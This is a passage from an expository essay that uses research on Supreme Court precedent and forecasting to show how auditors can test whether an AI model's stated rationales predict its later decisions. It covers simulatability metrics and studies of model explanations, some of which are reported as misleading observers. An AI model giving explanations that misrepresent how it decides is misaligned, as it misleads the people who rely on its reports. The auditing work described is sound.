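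According to Rosenberg, in *Justice's Illusion*, Segal and Spaeth analysed 346 such votes. The justice kept to the earlier view in 90.8% of them and switched to the position of the precedent in the other 9.2%, about 32 votes. Every justice except Potter Stewart and Lewis Powell kept to the earlier view more than 80% of the time. Stewart switched six times, and three of those switches involved a single landmark precedent. Powell switched five times, and all five involved a single landmark precedent. These eight votes are about a quarter of all the switches, and they may reflect something peculiar to one or two precedents.

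*Majority Rule or Minority Will* (Spaeth and Segal 1999) extended the test to the Court's whole history. Spaeth and Segal assumed that precedent influences justices only if it leads them to a result they would not otherwise have reached. Bartels reports the book's overall finding that dissenters adhered to the precedent in 12% of later votes. Spaeth and Segal did find that precedent had a slight influence in the Court's least salient decisions.

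The test's great merit is that it gives precedent no credit for votes a justice would have cast anyway. But it doesn't fully support Spaeth and Segal's conclusion that "the justices are rarely influenced by stare decisis". Dissenters are the justices least likely to accept a precedent, and we can't infer from their votes how precedent affects justices who had no firm view of the question or who joined the Court after the precedent was set. The votes also don't show why the dissenters persisted. A justice may keep dissenting because she still thinks the majority misread the Constitution, but the test counts her as voting her preferences. The results are therefore stronger evidence that precedent didn't change the dissenters' votes than that ideology determined them.

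The switches are ambiguous too, because some of Segal and Spaeth's 32 may have had nothing to do with precedent. *Collegial Influence and Judicial Voting Change* examined votes in police search cases since 1961 and in cases that followed *Miranda*, and found that a justice's colleagues help to explain changes of vote. Its theory is that a new justice unsettles those already on the Court.

Knight and Epstein (1996), in *The Norm of Stare Decisis*, replied that researchers should look for the influence of precedent in the rules that opinions adopt, not in justices' votes. In their account, a justice modifies the rule she would prefer just enough to satisfy colleagues and lawyers, who expect respect for precedent. The same party may win either way. They counted how often lawyers cited precedents in their briefs, how often justices appealed to precedent in private conferences and in opinions,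 and how often the Court altered its precedents. The counts were consistent with a norm of respecting precedent.

Citation counts are weak evidence of influence, since even a justice who cared nothing for precedent would have reason to cite it. But Knight and Epstein are right that a vote can conceal a justice's reasons. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Court reaffirmed what it called the central holding of *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion ruling. It also replaced *Roe*'s trimester framework, which had ruled out nearly all restrictions in the first two trimesters, with a test that allowed more of them. Rosenberg, who sides with Justice Scalia's dissent, thinks Justice O'Connor used *Roe* as cover for her own policy. Her vote is consistent with that reading, but also with the opposite one, which Knight and Epstein's account allows, that precedent made her keep more of *Roe* than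 she would have liked.

Some evidence also comes from studies that look at something other than votes. In *The U.S. Supreme Court's Incorporation and Interpretation of Precedent*, Spriggs and Hansford studied how the Court's opinions treat earlier decisions. They found that strongly negative treatment of a precedent depended partly on its legal relevance and on whether the Court had already treated it badly. Under the attitudinal model, such history should make no difference.

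### Whether a ruling changes which facts matter

Mark Richards and Herbert Kritzer suggested in 2002 that precedent affects justices mainly by changing what they pay attention to. They used the term *jurisprudential regime* for a key precedent, or a set of related ones, that structures how the justices evaluate the important elements of cases in some area of law. A regime does not determine results. To detect one, a researcher estimates how much each fact of a case affects the justices' votes, separately before and after the key ruling, and checks whether those effects have changed.

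Richards and Kritzer first tried this on freedom of speech. Kritzer and Richards (2003), in *Jurisprudential Regimes and Supreme Court Decisionmaking*, then applied it to the constitutional ban on establishing a religion. In *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), the Court held that a law survives this ban only if it has a secular purpose, its main effect neither advances nor inhibits religion, and it does not entangle the government excessively with religion. Kritzer and Richards collected 760 votes cast between 1947 and 2000 and estimated how each fact multiplied the odds that a justice would vote to uphold a law:

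| Fact about the law | Before *Lemon* | After *Lemon* |
|---|---|---|
| It requires government monitoring | 11.4 | 0.45 |
| Historical practice supports it | 60.4 | No clear effect |
| It provides a general service, such as school transport | 11.6 | No clear effect |
| It is neutral between religions | No clear effect | 2.5 |
| It has no secular purpose | No clear effect | 0.58 |

After *Lemon*, the facts that mattered were those the Court had told judges to consider in that ruling. The most striking change was in monitoring, which had helped laws survive but became a reason to strike them down after the Court warned against entanglement. The estimates for neutrality and secular purpose were too imprecise to establish that their weight had changed. Kritzer and Richards then ran a *Chow test*, which checks whether separate weights for the two periods fit the votes better than a single set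 does, by more than chance would explain. The separate weights did fit better by that standard. The result held when they kept only the seven justices who had decided cases in both periods, so new appointments cannot account for it.

Ideology still mattered after *Lemon*. The odds that the most conservative justice would uphold a law were about nine times the odds that the most liberal would. Scalia complained that the Court cited *Lemon* "only when useful". If Kritzer and Richards are right, a precedent can change how justices decide, even though Segal and Spaeth found that it seldom converts those who opposed it.

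Lax and Rader (2010), in *Legal Constraints on Supreme Court Decision Making*, objected that the Chow test treats every vote as an independent observation. But up to nine justices vote on the same dispute after reading the same briefs, and disputes in the same term also have things in common. Only 123 of the votes in Kritzer and Richards's main analysis came from before *Lemon*. At eight or nine votes per dispute, that is about fourteen disputes, which is very few for estimating the weights of five facts. One or two unusual disputes could easily produce a multiplier of 60.

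Lax and Rader proposed a *randomization test* instead. In this kind of test, researchers randomly reassign cases to "before" and "after" many times and count how often a random division produces as large a difference as the real one. If this happens often, the real difference could easily be due to chance. Using their test, Lax and Rader found little evidence that precedents affect voting.

Kritzer and Richards (2010), in *Taking and testing jurisprudential regimes seriously*, answered that the Chow test had been only part of their case. They had also tried dividing the votes at other dates, and they had accepted a change only if it made sense in light of the ruling. In two other areas of law, they had found statistically significant changes that made no legal sense and had not counted them. Those findings somewhat weaken their defence, because a test that detects changes too easily would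 be expected to produce such results. When Kritzer and Richards repeated their tests with an allowance for clustered votes, only some of their original results survived.

Later work relaxed the assumption of a single break at a date the researcher picks. Pang and colleagues, in *Endogenous Jurisprudential Regimes*, built a statistical model that estimates from the votes when any breaks occurred. Bartels and O'Geen (2015), in *The Nature of Legal Change on the U.S. Supreme Court*, set out two alternatives to regimes, in which the law can evolve gradually or hardly change.

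### Measuring how far a legal rule displaces ideology

Michael Bailey and Forrest Maltzman based their rival prediction on the public positions that presidents and members of Congress take on Supreme Court cases. Precedent does not bind these politicians, so their positions suggest how the cases would be decided on policy preferences alone. In 2008 Bailey and Maltzman reported that legal considerations, including respect for precedent, influenced the justices' votes beyond the effect of policy preferences, and influenced some justices more than others.

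Bartels asked the slightly different question of how much ideology affects votes under one legal rule compared with another. After two rulings in 1972, the Court applied *strict scrutiny* to laws that regulate the content of speech. The government must show that such a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Laws that regulate only the time, place or manner of speech get *intermediate scrutiny*, with no presumption for either side. The Court gives very little protection to obscenity, advertising and some other kinds of speech, and presumes that laws restricting them are valid.

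Bartels analysed 4,985 votes in 570 free-speech cases between 1953 and 1998. After the 1972 rulings, the coefficient for ideology's effect on votes was 3.92 under strict scrutiny and 6.60 under intermediate scrutiny. Before those rulings, it was 6.84 for laws that regulated content. So strict scrutiny seems to have reduced the effect of ideology considerably without removing it. The model groups votes by case and year, which makes it less vulnerable to Lax and Rader's criticism. The main ideology scores had a different weakness, because other scholars had derived them from the justices' own votes. Bartels therefore repeated the analysis with scores based on newspaper editorials from the time of each justice's appointment, and got similar results.

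Ideology mattered about as much for the least protected kinds of speech as it did under intermediate scrutiny, even though the rule for such speech also favours one side. So a rule that clearly favours one result does not always constrain the justices. An auditor should likewise be reluctant to assume that every rationale binds a model equally, and one who averages over many rationales may miss a few that bind strongly.

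All of these studies also depend on which cases the Court agreed to hear. The justices choose nearly all their cases and avoid easy ones. When a precedent settles a question completely, people stop litigating it or the Court declines to hear their cases, so the clearest successes of precedent never enter the data.

Kastellec and Lax (2008), in *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics*, measured how much case selection can distort results. They took real search-and-seizure cases from the federal appeals courts and simulated a Supreme Court that gave each fact a known weight. In each run the Court heard 300 cases, about 120 chosen by some strategy, such as preferring close cases, and the rest at random. Kastellec and Lax analysed the results in the way political scientists usually do, and repeated the exercise 1,000 times for each strategy. The extent of a search affected the simulated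 Court's decisions, but under every non-random strategy except one, the analysis detected this effect in no more than 38% of runs.

Kastellec and Lax also re-examined a study by Klein and Hume, who had used weights estimated from Supreme Court decisions to predict how the Court would have decided appeals court cases. Klein and Hume counted an appeals court as noncompliant when its decision differed from the prediction, which happened in 21% of cases. Kastellec and Lax noticed that in 42% of the noncompliant decisions, the judges had ruled against their own political leaning. Liberal judges, for instance, had apparently defied the Supreme Court to uphold a police search. Judges have little reason to defy a higher court for a result they dislike, so the predictions were probably wrong. An auditor can run the same check on a model. If the model's departures from a rationale often also go against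 its usual tendencies, the auditor may have misread the rationale or misjudged the tendencies.

### Forecasting cases from attitudes and from the law

The attitudinal model also implies that someone who knows the justices' politics and a few crude facts about a case should be able to predict the result. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) describes how Theodore Ruger and colleagues tested this with a prediction contest on the Supreme Court's 2002 Term. They compared a statistical model's predictions with those of 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, who predicted only cases in their own fields. The model used six features of each case: the appeals court it came from, the area of law, the type of petitioner, the type of respondent, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner had made a constitutional claim.

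The model and the experts each predicted 67% to 68% of the votes correctly. But the model predicted 75% of the case results and the experts only 59%, or 66% when the experts on each case pooled their predictions by voting. The model must therefore have done better on the votes that decided cases.

The contest shows that a long legal education and a close reading of the case may add less to a forecast than one would expect, at least for a court that mostly hears hard cases. It is not quite a test of politics against law, because the experts could consider politics and one of the model's features was the legal issue.

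Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman followed in 2017 with a larger model that covered nearly two centuries of decisions and predicted each term from earlier ones. It got 72% of votes and 70% of cases right. But it used information a real forecaster would not have, including the date of the Court's decision, which is informative because a divided Court tends to take longer. When Stiglitz tried the method on the October 2024 Term, removing information unknown at the time of argument lowered case accuracy from 75% to 73% and left vote accuracy at 68%.

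This problem is worse when a forecaster works from the text of judgments. In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues used the text of European Court of Human Rights judgments, with the verdicts removed, to predict whether the court had found a violation. Their predictions were 79% accurate. The section describing the facts was especially useful for prediction, but the court writes that section after hearing the case, usually when it already knows how it will rule. Judges who have decided against a government may describe a prison cell in more detail than judges who have decided for it. High accuracy may therefore only show that the writing reflects the verdict. Auditors face the same risk if they test a model on case summaries that the model wrote after deciding.

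Stiglitz avoided this by using only documents that existed before the decision: the lower court's ruling, the written briefs and the transcript of the oral argument. He trained a version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model with 70 billion parameters, on the terms from 2010 to 2023 and tested it on the October 2024 Term. These were the results for that term:

| Forecaster | Votes | Cases |
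|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's language model | 74% | 82% |
| The method of Katz, Bommarito and Blackman | 68% | 75% |
| An adapted version of the 2002 contest model | 68% | 72% |
| Players in an online prediction game | 81% | 76% |
| A guess that the Court always reverses | 65% | 73% |

The always-reverse guess does so well because the justices tend to take cases they think a lower court got wrong. An accuracy of 75% is only two points better than this guess, which requires no information about the case. The language model's six-point lead over the human players amounts to only three or four cases, since the term had fewer than sixty. The human players did better on individual votes, though they could read commentary and wait until just before the decision to make their final predictions.

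Reading the briefs and arguments improved predictions of votes by six points over using a handful of crude facts. This is some evidence that the legal materials contain information about votes beyond the justices' known attitudes, but it doesn't show that the legal arguments changed any votes. For example, the language model learned that Justice Thomas tends to vote to reverse when Justice Sotomayor is critical of the party defending the lower court's ruling. That may be because both justices see the same weaknesses in the ruling, rather than because her questions influence him.

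Stiglitz also trained a version without the transcripts of oral argument. It was clearly less accurate, especially for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor, but hardly worse for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. The transcripts therefore help a forecaster, but perhaps only because some justices' questions reveal a decision they have already made. An AI's stated rationale can likewise help predict its later decisions without influencing them.

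Poor prediction also doesn't rule out influence. As Stiglitz points out, valid legal considerations often conflict in Supreme Court cases. Two conflicting precedents may each strongly influence a justice, and an observer who knows both will still struggle to predict the vote.

### Finding a model's default

A model's *default* is how it would decide a case without any influence from the rationale. Researchers who study courts have to infer a judge's default from old dissents, newspaper editorials or the opinions of politicians, but an auditor can often observe a model's default directly.

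Suppose an online forum uses a language model to moderate posts. The model removes an angry post "because it names a private individual", and the forum stores this ruling to show to the model alongside later posts. An auditor first gives the model new posts without the stored ruling, several times each in fresh conversations, to find its default decisions. The auditor then repeats the test on the same posts with the ruling included. Only the ruling has changed, so any difference larger than the random variation between runs is an effect of showing the ruling.

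This doesn't work if the forum never shows the ruling to the model, because a fresh run without the ruling is then just another decision of the kind the auditor wants to predict. The rival prediction has to come from somewhere else, such as the model's record on other posts or the answers of similar models. A statistical forecast can use a post's tone, length and topic, but not whether the post names a private individual. Otherwise the forecast would already include the rationale, and would hardly ever disagree with the prediction based on it. Even with a good rival prediction, the test can show only that the rationale binds predictively.

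The rival prediction also has to be a good one, because almost any rationale would look informative compared with a coin toss. An auditor should at least try the equivalent of the always-reverse guess, which for a strict moderator might be that it removes everything, and use whichever rival predicts best on posts that the rationale does not cover.

### Counting the cases where the predictions differ

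In a hypothetical audit of the forum, the auditor collects 200 new posts that name a private individual, 160 hostile and 40 polite. The rationale predicts that the model will remove all of them. Without the stored ruling, the model usually removes each hostile post and keeps each polite one. With the ruling, it removes 152 hostile posts and 26 polite ones.

The rationale correctly predicted 178 of the 200 decisions, or 89%. But the default alone would have predicted 166, or 83%, consisting of the 152 hostile posts that the model removed and the 14 polite ones that it kept. Both predictions were the same for every hostile post, so only the 40 polite posts provide evidence about the ruling's influence. The model followed the rationale on 26 of those, or 65%.

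Forty cases leave a lot of uncertainty. With $\hat p = 0.65$, $n = 40$ and $z = 1.96$, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate (the Wilson interval) is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

which runs from about 50% to 78%.

How impressive 26 out of 40 is depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know which prediction is more reliable when they conflict would compare it with one half. The result is only just better than that, since a fair coin would come up heads at least 26 times in 40 about 4% of the time. An auditor who wants to know whether the ruling influenced the model would compare it with how many of the same polite posts the model removes in separate runs without the ruling. Suppose that number is four. The ruling then raised the removal rate from 10% to 65%, an increase of 55 percentage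 points, with a margin of error of roughly 17 points. That is strong evidence of influence, even though the rationale is still an unreliable guide to any single decision.

In Segal and Spaeth's data, dissenters followed the precedent in 9.2% of votes, far below one half, so their earlier views predicted their votes much better than the precedent did. But measuring the precedent's influence requires knowing how often they would have changed their minds without it. Precedent had a small but real effect if that rate is 2%, and almost none if it is 9%.

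The auditor should use one set of runs to select the posts and a separate set to measure the default, because the model's decisions on close calls vary from run to run. Suppose the model removes a polite post half the time, whether or not it sees the ruling. If the auditor tries the post once without the ruling and the model happens to keep it, the auditor will count it among the posts where default and rationale disagree. In the next run the model has an even chance of removing it, and a removal would look as if the model had followed the ruling. If 20 of the 40 posts were like this, about ten of the 26 removals would come from chance.

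The ruling may also make the model stricter about all posts, whether or not they name anyone. To check, the auditor can show the model the ruling with polite posts that name nobody. If removals rise by a similar amount for these posts, the model has responded to an example of a removal and has probably not applied the reason.

Lax and Rader's objection applies here as well. It is tempting to write eight polite posts and produce five variants of each, but a model that removes one variant will probably remove the others. When cases come in groups of $m$ and answers within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the sample is worth about

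$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. With five variants and a correlation of 0.5, the 40 posts are worth about 13, and the interval around 65% widens to between 39% and 84%. To estimate the rate to within ten points either way, the auditor would need about 90 posts that are genuinely different from one another.

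## Choosing analogous cases and measuring what the rationale predicts

An auditor who needs 90 posts or 200 refund requests can edit old cases one fact at a time, ask another model to write new ones, or search the records for similar real cases. The choice can affect the audit's result, because the same rationale can seem to predict decisions well in one set of cases and not at all in another.

An analogous case is a later case to which the stated rationale, read fairly, applies. A case can closely resemble the first without meeting this condition. Suppose a second lamp request is identical to the first except that the customer reported the crack on day 10. The shop's model refused the first request for lateness, and that reason doesn't commit it to any decision on the second. A reader will probably expect a refund, and an auditor can test that expectation as a forecast, but should report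 the results separately from those for cases the rationale covers.

### Where the cases come from

The simplest method, and the one that isolates a cause most cleanly, is to change one fact and leave the rest alone. If the shop's model refuses a refund when the customer reports the crack after 45 days and reliably grants it when she reports after 20, the delay made the difference. But decisions often depend on combinations of facts. Suppose the model would grant a refund for a late report only if the package were unopened and the helpline had told the customer to wait. An auditor who changes one of these facts at a time will get a refusal each time and wrongly conclude that neither matters.

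Changing one fact can also produce a case that makes no sense. When Mayne and colleagues applied another team's single-edit method to their own data, it produced an executive earning less than $3,000 a month, a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause at or after 40, and a car that hit a barrier yet killed the pedestrians on a crossing. A model's answer to such a case may be a reaction to the contradiction, so it is weak evidence of how the model decides real cases.

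A language model can write the analogous cases even when no table of facts can describe them. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) used this method. It was the first study to test free-text explanations by whether they help people predict a model's answers to altered questions. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there seldom eat pork. Anyone who had read that explanation would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it answered that it is not.

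With this method, it is hard to decide whether an explanation covers a new case. One model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years on average and humans about 80. Annotators disagreed about whether this tells a reader how the model will answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some thought it did, since the model would presumably compare lifespans again, while others thought it didn't, because the explanation doesn't mention turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues settled such disputes by asking whether the explanation, together with common sense, *entails* an answer. Only about 59% of the model-written questions in that dataset met this standard. The share can vary a lot between tasks. When Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new cases, its explanations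 covered 74 of 76 news articles but only 52 of 90 medical queries.

Even when everyone agrees that a reason applies, a test may measure differences in factual belief instead of whether the model follows its reason. Suppose a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. It is then asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A bill weighs about a gram, so an informed reader will predict that the model will answer yes. If the model believes that a bill weighs three grams, it will answer no, even though it compared the weights exactly as its explanation implied. The prediction fails because the reader and the model disagree about the bill's weight. Lawyers similarly distinguish misapplying a rule from applying the right rule to mistaken facts.

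Mayne and colleagues use this example from Chen and colleagues to argue against test cases far removed from the original. Chen and colleagues tolerated the problem because finding out what a model believes in every case would take too long. They told annotators to use their own knowledge wherever the explanation didn't cover something. An auditor can often avoid the problem by writing the relevant facts into the case. If the question gives both weights, the reader only has to predict the comparison.

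Mayne and colleagues used real cases for most of their tests. Six of their datasets describe each patient, employee or bank customer with 8 to 13 facts, with numbers such as age grouped into ranges. They paired each person with others who differed in at most two facts (a *Hamming distance* of at most two). These pairs are plausible and can reveal how facts combine. They are less useful for finding causes, because when two facts differ, either could explain a changed decision. The procedure also skipped anyone with fewer than ten close neighbours in the data. This excludes the most unusual people, for whom a reader may most need the rationale because there are few similar decisions to go by.

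Automated agents can now do much of this work. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds odd behaviour in a model's answers to real users' prompts and then runs 5 to 15 experiments to explain it. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The system discards edits that change several things at once. For testing predictions, it counts an edit as effective if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it moved the rate by 15 or less. This gives reliable labels but leaves out edits with effects between those thresholds, and many of the facts that affect a refund decision may have effects of that size.

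A sensible plan for the shop is to start with logged requests that differ in one or two facts, add cases that change a single fact where its effect needs isolating, and have a model write only the cases the logs lack. The auditor should report results for each source separately, since a rationale may predict decisions well on one and badly on another.

### Precision, generality and gain

*Counterfactual simulatability* is the degree to which an explanation of one decision lets an observer infer the model's answers to altered versions of the case. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which uses the idea to train models, gives the example of a model that says it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". The policy is poor, but the explanation, if true, is excellent by this measure because anyone can use it to predict which prompts the model will refuse.

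Chen and colleagues measured two aspects of it. Let $h_e(x')$ be the answer that an observer infers for a new case $x'$ after reading explanation $e$, and let $o_{x'}$ be the model's actual answer. Let $C^*$ be the set of new cases for which the observer can infer an answer at all. *Precision* is the share of these inferences that turn out to be right:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h_e(x') = o_{x'}\right].$$

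*Generality* is the variety of the cases that the explanation covers. With $\alpha(x', x'')$ as a measure of how similar two cases are, such as the overlap in their wording,

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{the average of } \alpha(x', x'') \text{ over all pairs of different cases in } C^*.$$

An explanation that people don't eat meat is more general than one that Muslims don't eat pork, much as a broad ratio decidendi covers more disputes than a narrow one.

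The explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84% on yes-or-no questions. Precision was unrelated to generality and almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation, with correlations of about 0.01 to 0.02 for plausibility. Noisy ratings can't account for the plausibility result, because raters' plausibility scores correlated with each other at about 0.38. An auditor therefore can't use persuasiveness as a sign that a rationale predicts well.

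Precision's weakness is its lack of a baseline. An observer who knew only the model's first answer might also have been right 80% of the time. Limpijankit and colleagues extended the measure to longer texts by splitting each explanation into separate points and counting how many appeared in the model's next answer. Precision was 81% to 89% for news summaries and 51% to 59% for medical suggestions. But one typical point was that a summary should include the key event, as nearly any summary would.

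*Simulatability gain* supplies the baseline. An observer predicts each new answer twice, without the explanation and with it, having seen the original case and the model's answer to it both times. The gain is the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}.$$

An observer who is already right 90% of the time can gain at most ten points, while one who is right 60% of the time can gain forty. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible, which gives the *normalized simulatability gain*, or NSG:

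$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

NSG is the net share of the observer's mistakes that the explanation removes. It is 1 if the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 if it makes no difference on balance, and negative if it causes more mistakes than it removes. It is unstable when the observer makes few mistakes without the explanation. If the baseline accuracy on 200 cases is 98%, there are four mistakes, and one more correct prediction raises NSG by 0.25.

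### What explanations added for eighteen models

Mayne and colleagues measured NSG in January 2026 for eighteen models from five families: Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models answered yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, the recurrence of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of cases, 7,000 in all. Five models served as observers, and the main results average over them. (Four of the five were also among the eighteen.)

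Every model's explanations helped the observers predict its answers, raising their accuracy from 64–75% to 70–82% across models. NSG ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for a small Gemma model. GPT-5.2 scored 35% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28%, so beyond a modest size, more capable models did not necessarily give better explanations. For the Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini models, explanations helped more when the model had reported high confidence in its answer. For Opus 4.5, the gain was 17 points at high confidence and 9 at medium.

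The averages hide large differences between subjects. NSG was 43% on diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas. Several models had a negative NSG on the dilemmas, including a Gemma model that scored 34% overall but −30% there. A smaller test with questions about social stereotypes also gave low scores, of 3% and 9%. These low scores may have less to do with the subject than with how the researchers built the cases. They generated the dilemmas by computer and had a model write the altered stereotype questions, whereas they took the other six datasets from existing records.

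Mayne and colleagues also counted the cases in which all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation, as they were when GPT-5.2 swerved. These cases made up 6% to 15% of pairs for the ten models they list, and about 7% for the most advanced ones. The researchers call these explanations "highly misleading", which is a little strong because the count doesn't show that the observers would have been right without the explanation.

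### Why another model's explanation works almost as well

A positive NSG might seem to show that the model has revealed how it decides. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three best models in each family and observers from outside the families involved. These were the average NSGs:

| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation | Advantage, in points |
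|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The advantage is consistent but small. Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. However, another model that agreed with the first model's answer, but had no access to its workings, provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

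One reason may be that observers too often predict that a decision will change when a fact in the case changes, and explanations correct this. One observer, Qwen3-32B, wrongly predicted a change in 39% of the pairs where the decision stayed the same, and in 20% after it read the explanations. Any explanation that makes a solid case for the original answer might have this effect, whoever wrote it.

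Explanations also contain reasoning about the problem itself, and many models respond to that reasoning in the same way. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, gave one model's reasoning to others after removing any explicit statement of the answer. On medical calculations, agreement between the models rose from 25% to as much as 66%, and they often agreed on a wrong answer. If a rationale would lead most models to the same conclusion, it will help an observer predict most models' answers.

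An auditor testing whether a rationale contains information specific to the audited model should therefore repeat the test with explanations from a different model. An auditor who only wants to know whether customers can rely on the rationale can skip this control, because a prediction based on general good sense is just as useful.

The score also depends on the observer. With explanations, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65% to 77%, an NSG of 34%. Gemini 3 Flash, a more accurate observer, rose from 79% to 84%, an NSG of 23%. For the one model tested, NSG also fell steadily as the new cases differed from the original in more facts, up to five. Scores from two audits are comparable only if the observers were similar and the new cases differed from the originals in a similar number of facts.

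### The ceiling set by the model's own randomness

No observer can reliably predict a close call, because the model itself decides it both ways. Suppose that across many runs, the model answers yes to case $i$ in a share $p_i$ of them. The best possible observer would always predict the more common answer, and its expected accuracy over $n$ cases would be

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(p_i,\, 1 - p_i).$$

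The highest attainable NSG follows from putting this ceiling in place of $\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}$ in the formula for NSG.

Mayne and colleagues ran two of their models repeatedly to find this limit. Qwen3-32B had an NSG of 35.6% out of a possible 77.8%, and Gemma 3 27B had 34.9% out of a possible 91.0%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's. The rest comes from incomplete or incorrect explanations, or from observers who misapplied them.

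The same figures help interpret the "highly misleading" explanations. A maximum NSG of 91.0% implies that even a perfect observer would have mispredicted Gemma's answers in roughly 2.6% of pairs. All five observers were wrong in 6.2%, so in at least 3.6% the explanation failed to predict Gemma's usual answer. For Qwen, a perfect observer would have been wrong in about 6.4% of pairs and all five were wrong in 7.4%, so most of its apparently misleading explanations could have preceded an unusual answer.

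An auditor needs a fair number of runs to estimate the ceiling. If a case is a true coin toss and the auditor runs it five times, the more common answer will make up 69% of the runs on average, although no observer could predict the answer with better than 50% accuracy. Twenty runs reduce this error considerably. It also helps to find each case's more common answer in one set of runs and then check how often it recurs in another.

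In an honest rationale for a close call, the model would admit that it could have gone either way. Mayne and colleagues write that they never saw this, but they also quote GPT-5.2 telling the user that it had chosen one side of a dilemma "arbitrarily". Such an admission doesn't raise the NSG score, because the observer still has to predict a single answer. The auditor can check the admission by rerunning the case.

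### When explanations help or distract human readers

Most of these observers were language models, but Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 human volunteers to predict how GPT-4, described to them as a "robot", would answer yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw a question, the robot's answer and a follow-up question. They predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up, then predicted it again after reading the robot's explanation.

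Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is an NSG of about 5%. That is roughly 15 more correct predictions on 700 follow-up questions (100 of each of seven types), and it could well be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of this increase may come from seeing each question a second time, but readers whose confidence rises much more than their accuracy will rely on the model too much.

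The change in accuracy depended on the type of follow-up question. Accuracy rose by six points when the researchers added background facts to the question, and by four when they replaced a key word with a related one. It hardly changed, or fell slightly, on the three sets of follow-ups written by language models. An auditor who used only model-written cases would have concluded that the explanations did not help people.

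The volunteers also gave reasons for their predictions, and these suggest when an explanation is useful. An explanation helped when it included a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. One volunteer learned from an explanation that free school lunches go to eligible students, and correctly inferred how the robot would answer a question about guaranteed lunches. An explanation added little when the follow-up was nearly the same as the original question, because volunteers just predicted the same answer. It also didn't help when the follow-up changed a condition assumed in the explanation. According to one explanation, a person could buy a Boeing 737 "if all conditions align", and the volunteer could not tell what would happen if they didn't.

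Some explanations made predictions worse by including a vivid detail that was irrelevant to the answer. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A reader inferred that the robot would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

Language models serving as observers in the same study did not behave like these readers. A weaker model gained about 31 points from the explanations and a stronger one about 15. The models may have differed from people partly because they could decline to guess when they had no explanation. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, but that study asked a narrower question about what an explanation entails. If an audit is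 meant to show what customers will expect, at least some of the observers should be people.

### Rationales compared with lists of features

A rationale is only one way to explain a decision. Software can alter parts of the input, see how the answer changes, and list the parts that mattered most. In a second study, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared such lists with rationales. Three small open-weight models answered questions about short Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to 1,204 other questions about the same passages. The gains below are in the percentage of predictions that matched the model's answer exactly:

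| Explanation given to the observer | Gain, in points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 |
| That sentence and its key word, rewritten by a model | 2 to 2 |
| A rationale written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The most influential single word | −1 to 1 |

The large gains need some care because GPT-5 mini saw the questions and the model's first answer but not the passage, so an explanation could help by revealing what the passage contained. In one example, GPT-5 mini first guessed that an "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded in 1890. After seeing in the reasoning that the passage described only an Office of *Western* Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would call the question unanswerable. As in the dollar-bill problem, the explanation supplied a missing fact. For one model, even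 a randomly chosen sentence raised accuracy by about 4 points, compared with 17 for the most influential sentence. An auditor can avoid this problem by giving the observer everything the model had.

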